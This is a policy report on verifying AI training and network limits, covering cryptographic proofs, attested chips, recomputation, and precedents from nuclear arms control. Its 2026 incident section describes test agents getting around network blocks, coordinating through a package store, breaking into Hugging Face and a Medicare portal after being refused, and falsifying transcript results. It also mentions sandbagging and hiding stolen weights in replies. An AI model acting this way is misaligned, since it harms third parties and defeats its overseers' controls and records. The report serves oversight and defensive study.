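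Song cites measurements in which sealing an H100 reduced its output by 2.9 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. Even the larger loss is trivial compared with the extra computation a cryptographic proof requires. Developers also have their own reasons to install such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

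The difficulty is that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and has to rely on the chip's secrets staying hidden from the developer, who has the chip on the premises and unlimited time to attack it. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that the H100's maker does not claim protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A regulator might accept this if the chip sat in a room with cameras and a tamper-proof seal. A rival state probably would not, especially if the chip came from the country it was checking. Large models make the problem harder because two terabytes of weights need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the seal has to cover all the chips and the connections between them.

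Attestation also doesn't show where the weights came from, so a developer could submit a harmless model that no customer uses. The agreed program should therefore release a hash of the weights along with the score, so that the verifier can compare the hash with the commitment for the model in service. A model that detects the test may still score below its actual ability, as the sandbagging models did in the British auditing game.

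### Recomputation

Recomputation checks a logged reply by running the request again. The developer supplies the logged prompt, the reply, the weights and the seed, which is the number that fixes the model's random choices between likely tokens. Computers in the secured room, such as those in Cankaya's design, rerun the request, and the only result that leaves the room is whether the outputs match. This requires no elaborate cryptography or trusted chip, but both sides have to trust the room and at least one of the computers in it.

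Rerunning a sampled request takes about as much computing as the original run. It can take less, because the reply is already known and a computer can process all its tokens in one pass instead of producing them one by one. Rerunning 300 of ten million daily requests adds about 0.003 per cent to the developer's computing bill.

Rounding causes trouble here too, since an honest rerun on different chips may not reproduce every token. One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. Song reports that the version in Verde, a system for settling disputes over computations, slowed inference on a single chip by 58 to 98 per cent. Most researchers have instead looked for statistics that tolerate small differences but still expose a different model. Song summarises the results of three such methods:

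| Method | How it compares outputs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC (2025) | The developer stores 258 bytes of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and the verifier compares them with a rerun | Tolerates differences between chips |
| DiFR (2025) | The rerun uses the same seed, or compares compressed internal values | Area under the curve above 0.999 for detecting a model cut down to 4-bit weights |
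| SVIP (2024) | A small second model learns to recognise the internal values of the right model | Misses under 5 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flags under 3 per cent of honest outputs |

An area under the curve of 0.999 means that, given one genuine and one substituted sample, the method ranks the substituted one as more suspicious 99.9 per cent of the time. The error rate cannot be determined from this figure alone, because it also depends on the threshold the verifier sets for making an accusation.

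SVIP's error rates would be too high to justify accusing a developer after a single check. If 10 of 1,000 checks involved a real substitution, a verifier that missed 5 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest results would make nine or ten correct accusations and about 30 false ones. If the errors were independent, requiring three failed checks in a row would reduce wrongful accusations to about one honest developer in 37,000 and still catch 86 per cent of substitutions. But a peculiarity of one developer's chips would probably affect all three checks, so the real improvement would be smaller.

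Recomputation can also help to stop theft through permitted messages. A thief with access to the servers could steer a model's random choices so that the words of its replies encode stolen weights. If the seed is fixed in advance, rerunning the model exposes most of this tampering. With current prototypes, data could still be hidden in about 1 per cent of traffic, so stealing the model in the running example would take about five and a half years instead of 20 days. At the 0.01 per cent that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for, it would take almost 550 years. Recomputation works only for text that a model wrote, so an attached file would need a separate check.

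### Proof of identity and proof of compliance

A valid proof shows that the model behind a given commitment produced a particular output, but someone still has to establish what that model is. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment from a party they trust, because a developer could otherwise commit to a cheap model and give it the name of an expensive one.

It is still worth proving which model produced a reply. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could change how a model behaves for a few users, or even one, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. The hidden restriction in the first version of Claude Fable 5 was such a change. Customers could have detected it with an exact proof for every reply, but a proof with a generous tolerance might not have revealed it.

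But a proof that model M wrote a reply doesn't show that M is safe. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to certify a hidden model's scores on a set of tests. At FlashProve's speed, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to prove the results of a 1,000-question test. The inputs in South and Camuto's method are public, so a developer can train the model on them beforehand. Attested hardware avoids this by keeping the questions secret. With either method, how much a good score reveals about the model depends on the test.

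The proof also does not show that M's training stayed within limit A, because the same weights give the same replies whether they took 6 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to produce. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which describes another system for proving inference, explicitly excludes verifying training. If proving a training run took 70 to 95 times as long as the run itself, the ratio FlashProve has for prompts, the same cluster would need about 5.5 to 7.5 years to prove the 29-day run in the example.

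A proof of inference also doesn't show that no other model is running. A developer could prove every reply it sends to customers while a forbidden run occupies other chips. Proofs of inference could help account for compute by confirming that some chip time went to declared work, but a developer could still overstate how much. Song cites research on "hollow" models, in which most of the committed weights are zero or follow a simple pattern. The developer can produce these models' replies with a fraction of the computation that their size suggests, and use the spare chip time for other work.

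Timing is a further problem for limit B. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that FlashProve generates its proof after the reply, so a tampered reply can arrive before anyone detects it. A proof can therefore only help explain a message to an unlisted address after it has been sent, whereas a gateway can stop it.

Anthropic's own claims are in keeping with this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". One use Anthropic suggests is a rule that developers may serve only approved models, which is a rule about identity and fits the method well. Limits A and B fit it less well, and each method could settle only part of them:

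| Method | Part of limit A it could settle | Part of limit B it could settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model in service is the one whose training records an auditor checked | A declared model wrote the text of a message | Other models and other training runs; where the message went |
| Attested hardware | Agreed code added up the FLOP in the training records it received | The gateway runs the software that the verifier approved | Whether the records are complete; whether a line bypasses the gateway |
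| Recomputation | A sample of chip time declared as inference really was inference | Messages written by a model have little room for stolen weights | Work and messages that nobody logged |

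## How boundaries failed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies entered outside computer systems without permission while their developers were testing them. Such acts would break limit B, so the incidents provide some evidence of how violations are discovered, whose records show them, and how long discovery takes.

The most complete evidence concerns OpenAI. In June, one of its agents entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, other agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while being tested. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

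| What the agents did | Date of action | Date noticed | Who noticed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left one another messages in an internal software store and used it to reach the internet | 12 to 26 May | About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI, in August |
| Entered the Medicare portal | 18 June (US time) | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September; the Australian government told the public on 24 September |
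| Took control of the internal software store | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; OpenAI recognised the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI's security monitoring and staff | OpenAI, in August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
| Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | OpenAI, in August |

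The delays range from less than a day to 55 days. The table includes only violations that somebody discovered, so it can't show how often boundaries fail. It also makes detection look faster than it is, because violations that are still undetected have no measured delay.

### Refusals at a boundary with a way round it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The agents could still install software packages from an internal store, which could connect to the outside and had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

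Many agents had a reason to look for a way out. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the software store. A verifier who read only the network controls' log would have seen the blocked attempt and could reasonably have concluded that the boundary worked. The controls worked for the traffic that passed through them, but OpenAI lacked complete mediation, meaning that some traffic could bypass them.

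Refusals had also been misleading earlier that week. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July after discovering that agents had taken control of it. On 6 July, the rebuilt store rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website. The attempts were not random tests, because the agents kept looking for whatever the repair had missed. Even if they had been random, by the formula for planted requests, three refusals would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

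### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had detected some of this behaviour well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, the day after agents took control of the software store, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The test continued until the store crashed on 4 July.

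Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the messages were. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the monitoring was fast enough. The failure was in the decision that followed. An outside verifier who received the same alert might have asked for a halt or made the same mistake.

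OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor the written reasoning of its agents. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after studying this incident. A fairer test would be a kind of attack the monitor's designers had not seen.

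### The victim's record

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own security data, in which an AI system separates real threats from routine noise. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from its own platform and from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service.

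OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert.

The investigation that followed uncovered stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own records contained the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

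Hugging Face was an independent writer in this case. Its record proved that an attack had happened, regardless of what OpenAI chose to log, and included details that linked the attack to OpenAI. But nobody made the connection until OpenAI looked into its own systems, which it did because of a separate intrusion. It is unknown how long Hugging Face would have needed to identify the attacker on its own.

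Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A verifier who plans to read such logs with a developer's model would need to make sure in advance that the safeguards will allow it.

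### What METR could establish

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

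The main exchange began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an unsolvable task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Some agents then took charge and assigned work to others. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

The agents' reasoning revealed a motive that a list of messages to outside addresses could not have shown. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI ran no such check. Its report describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had the stronger basis for judging motive because they traced particular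 messages to the reasoning behind them, though written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model.

The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

#### Access and its limits

The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the main message board, many of them fragments of larger files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

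They could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

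OpenAI limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

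#### Finding the gaps

The message board and the transcripts recorded many of the same events, so the investigators could check one against the other. During their second visit, they took a random sample of messages and found 15 about Hugging Face. They could trace only three of these to an agent in the 285 transcripts they then had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first 285.

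With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that sent them, and believed they had found the agent behind six more. That left one failure in 100, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 4.7 per cent on the share of messages from agents missing from the set. The investigators estimated that the set covered a smaller share of the agents' activity, a bit over 90 per cent, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

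This test is good at detecting accidental gaps. It is much weaker at detecting deliberate concealment, because OpenAI supplied both records and could have removed an agent from both. The investigators found no sign that it had. The test also covers only the main message board, and the investigators knew that agents had communicated elsewhere.

#### False entries in the transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified results, so that the transcript showed a command returning something it had not returned. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications.

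OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the investigators and the monitors used different logs. The difference matters to a verifier because, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments, a hash chain would not have exposed the false entries.

The investigators learned of the successful falsification only on their third visit, after receiving the fuller set. They had also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigation would score poorly for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's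 scale, however independent the people were.

### The Medicare portal

Evidence in the Medicare case came almost entirely from the developer's records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test when the Medicare web portal refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them.

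According to OpenAI, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The practical harm seems to have been small, but the agent got through despite being refused, as also happened at OpenAI's own boundary.

The Australian government did not notice the breach of its health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A victim can in principle write an independent record of a breach, but that record does not help a verifier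 if it lacks the necessary detail or nobody reads it.

OpenAI's records contained evidence of the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began searching billions of past test and training runs for misconduct. It had documented the breach by 12 August but waited another 29 days before telling the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

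OpenAI then emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public announcement came 98 days after the intrusion. Detection took 55 of those days, and checking and communication took the other 43, so a verifier needs a deadline for reporting as well as access to good logs.

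The case confirms that a developer's own log can be enough to prove a violation, but OpenAI searched its records only after an earlier scandal. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to review some 50 petabytes of data. It had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Few verifiers could afford to repeat such a search in full, and it would have been impossible if OpenAI had deleted the old runs.

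### Google and Anthropic

Less is public about the breaches at other companies. The Ukrainian-language article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind but gives no source, so the claim needs better support.

Anthropic's cases may be older. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The word "misconfigured" suggests that this boundary, too, did not enclose everything its designers thought it did. Because the order in which such cases become public also depends on when each company searches its logs, it is weak evidence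 of which company's agents misbehaved first.

At the Australian inquiry, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. That finding depends on what Anthropic recorded and how thoroughly it searched. Outsiders would need the websites' own records to check it, but the operator of the Medicare portal had missed an intrusion until the intruder's developer reported it.

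## Perimeter checks and inspections in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades checking arms limits at sites they wanted to keep secret from each other. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), they agreed to rely on satellites and other remote sensors, and eventually added data exchanges and on-site inspections. The closest precedent for a boundary record began in July 1988, when each country posted inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other country.

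### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, they had similar first stages, canisters and rail cars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

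The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but could not enter the plant. The Soviet Union received the same rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS also hosts, took care over complete mediation. Besides the main gate, the plant could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency. Each large shipment then went through these steps:

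1. Before the shipment reached the gate, the host declared it and stated whether it contained a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as the banned type.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they let it go.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no such missile, the host had to show that every large container inside held something else.
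4. If the host had declared a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside one.

Every month both sides signed a report of the declared missiles and the measurements, and each kept a copy, so neither could later change the record without the other noticing.

The eight viewings were a small sample. If 80 canisters left in a year and the inspectors chose eight at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a single hidden SS-20 and a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. The Americans therefore wanted an image of every missile.

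### The dispute over imaging

The United States planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine that would measure the second stage as the rail car passed through. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the US inspections, the United States did not consider the checks fully operational without it. But for the first 20 months, inspectors had to work without CargoScan, using only outside measurements and the eight viewings.

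When the machine was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its data on magnetic tape. *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that, in essence, they wanted to be sure the machine photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the missile's dimensions.

On 1 March, a rail car carrying a declared missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it under observation in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March, plant officials announced they were taking it away. The American commander had the canister opened and looked inside, but two more missiles left that day unscanned. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart.

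Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk. According to FAS's copy of the official history, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the treaty required. The machine was working by the end of March.

The inspectors kept independent records at the exit and could object to a shipment and report it, but they could not hold it. Recording and reporting were enough for the treaty's purpose because one undeclared SS-20 would have given the United States evidence of a violation without giving the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

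### Missiles the gate could not reveal

The On-Site Inspection Agency witnessed the elimination of the whole class of missiles and, according to FAS, carried out 452 inspections in addition to its work at Votkinsk. The treaty's success therefore owed much to inspectors who went inside bases and elimination sites.

A guard at a plant's gate sees only what leaves that plant after the guard arrives. In March 1990, the public learned that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a banned type of missile assembled at Votkinsk. The Soviet government replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. Whether or not that was true, even a perfect record of what left the Votkinsk gate from July 1988 onward could not have included them.

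SS-20s might also have been hidden at SS-25 bases, so the treaty included another check. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that six times in the first year, at American request, Soviet crews wheeled out all the SS-25s at a base and left them in view of satellites for 12 hours.

The right to monitor the gates lasted until 2001 at most, so the inspectors' record from Votkinsk could not settle later US complaints of Russian violations. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* notes that the United States made such complaints from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019.

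### IAEA seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, its staff enter the facilities. Between visits, they rely on cameras, radiation monitors and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or tampered with equipment. The IAEA reports that in 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field.

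An intact seal is evidence that the declared material is unchanged, but not that the declaration is complete. If inspectors measured the uranium in a container in March and find the seal unbroken in September, they have good reason to think the same uranium is still there, but the country may have another container it never declared.

The method also depends on an unbroken series of observations, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after attacks on the country's nuclear sites. It had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to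 take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that in November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was the clearest failure of checks limited to what a state declares. Before the Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre but had access to just four locations there, according to an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that their reports showed no significant diversion of the material they were checking, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards while seeking a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991).

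After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, but Iraq continued to hide its work. Its declaration of April 1991 covered only material it had already declared. FAS describes how Iraqi staff buried equipment for enriching uranium, dug it up and moved it between sites. At one military camp, guards kept inspectors waiting at the front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The IAEA later confirmed that Iraq had run another enrichment programme in Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad, and not at Tuwaitha, as Iraq had declared.

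The earlier inspectors may have checked every gram of declared material correctly, but their evidence did not support a conclusion about the whole country. Similarly, a perfect account of 100,000 declared chips does not rule out an undeclared data centre.

In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. For 2024, the agency concluded that declared material remained in peaceful use in 31 countries without the protocol, but it did not extend this conclusion to undeclared material. In its 2026 report on Iran, it stated that it could not give any credible assurance about undeclared material without the protocol. Zhao and colleagues' "undecidable" verdict on AI agents follows the same principle.

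### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Earlier treaties mostly counted missiles, bombers and submarines because these are easy to count. Checking warheads is harder because an inspector must establish that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. One proposed solution was an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows only whether it passed the check. But the host may suspect that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged it.

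Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed to avoid measuring the secret in the first place. A neutron source would shine through a warhead onto a set of detectors, much as X-rays shine through a body onto film. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a "negative" of the count it expects from a reference warhead, so that the two add up to a fixed total. With invented numbers and a total of 5,000, three detectors might read:

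| Detector | Secretly loaded | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 2,100 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the warhead is real, every detector reads about 5,000, a value the inspector already knew. Random variation would typically change a total by about 71 (the square root of 5,000), so a total of 5,600 is far too high to be chance. A mismatch does reveal something about the object, which gives the host another reason not to submit a fake.

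A dishonest host could load the detectors with a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object. A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, but about a 3 per cent chance over five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 per cent.

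Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues have since taken the idea beyond calculations, comparing real objects without revealing sensitive information about them. The method still shows only that an object matches the reference warhead, so if the reference is a dummy, an identical dummy will pass. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference have the same limitation.

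### Where AI differs

Limit B is the better fit for portal monitoring. The network exit serves as the gate, the list of addresses serves as the rule, and a carrier can keep a second record. The exit handles 10 million messages a day, compared with 400 to 500 vehicles a week entering and leaving Magna, but software can keep up with that traffic.

Stolen model weights are harder to stop than missiles. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry an SS-20, because a missile stage cut into small pieces would be unusable. A thief can split a file of weights into pieces of any size and rejoin them later, so inspectors cannot ignore even the smallest message. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place. After a gap in monitoring, nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium again and may find some missing, but a developer's weights look the same whether or not someone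 copied them.

For limit A, the comparison fails in another way. The INF Treaty banned production, but the inspectors at the gates could check only what left the factory. This was still useful because an army can't deploy a missile that stays in the factory. A developer, however, can use a forbidden model inside the building, for research or to train its successor, and send out only results that look lawful.

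Training also leaves no object for inspectors to count. They can count chips, but a treaty on training would still need something closer to the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, with wider access rights to search for undeclared sites.

### The price of assurance

Every right to inspect can expose secrets unrelated to the limit. This problem helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that inspectors would spy on the way to the sites. President Kennedy offered precautions for the journey, and conceded in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that a suspicious tremor might occur at a sensitive defence site.

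By April, Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year, and the United States and Britain had lowered their demand from about 20 to seven. If ten of 70 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, seven random inspections would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one, and three would have a 37 per cent chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better. The calculation can't determine what chance is high enough, and according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

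The two sides disagreed about the order of negotiation as well as the number of inspections. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, published by the U.S. State Department, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that they wanted to settle the inspection procedures before the quota, while Khrushchev wanted to settle the quota first. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which removed the need for inspections.

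In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that AI would make this conflict worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare training runs above a threshold. To check compliance, each side might ask about the other's chips, utilisation and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how quickly a rival can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

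Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run may also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports. A state must also consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future AI systems.

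Optimists reply that new technologies such as satellites and remote sensors let states verify more while intruding less. Daley accepts this but considers it incomplete. Votkinsk offers some support to each side. Soviet fears did delay the imaging, and according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents used the delay to argue that peace could not be verified. But the experts resolved the dispute within weeks by changing the machine and its procedures while preserving the necessary measurement.

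Perimeter checks needed only a missile stage's length and diameter. Compliance with Limit A depends on one number, but a verifier needs much more revealing evidence to calculate it. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the result from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what the systems collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this "filterability" and says it is still conjecture whether it can work against a hostile state. Zero-knowledge methods can limit what a check reveals, but governments must still decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

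Daley recommends that states test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades doing this for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, which could start with unofficial exercises among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists.

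## The two methods compared on the same violations

Four hypothetical violations show where inspection and boundary records differ. All four involve the developer in the running example, which has 100,000 declared chips and is subject to a cap of 10^26 FLOP (limit A) and a list of permitted addresses (limit B). The last violation breaks a limit on the model itself, which bans hidden purposes.

### A forbidden run on declared chips

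The developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on half its cluster over 69 days and declares the time as inference for customers.

The weights don't show how much computation went into them, and the developer won't volunteer the training logs of a forbidden run, so inspectors would need the authority to search the developer's storage systems and question its staff.

The scheduler's record shows 50,000 chips busy for 69 days on jobs labelled as inference, which is lawful. To check the label, the verifier needs a physical measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the current feeding the chips with a reference made from declared workloads. When the reference included every declared workload, the monitor flagged every type of hidden training tested and raised no alarm during ordinary text generation.

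However, the alarm doesn't identify its cause, so someone has to find out what the chips are running. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time, and a lawful workload missing from the reference also set it off almost continuously.

Building the reference also requires some inspection, because a developer could hide training in the examples it labels as inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the developer's code would provide correctly labelled examples.

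### The same run on undeclared chips

About 9,500 chips at a secret site could complete the same run in a year. Every model the developer hands over would pass inspection, and every boundary record from the declared cluster would be accurate and complete.

The verifier has to find the chips, and public sources don't show where most of them are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would be enough for more than 470 secret sites of this size.

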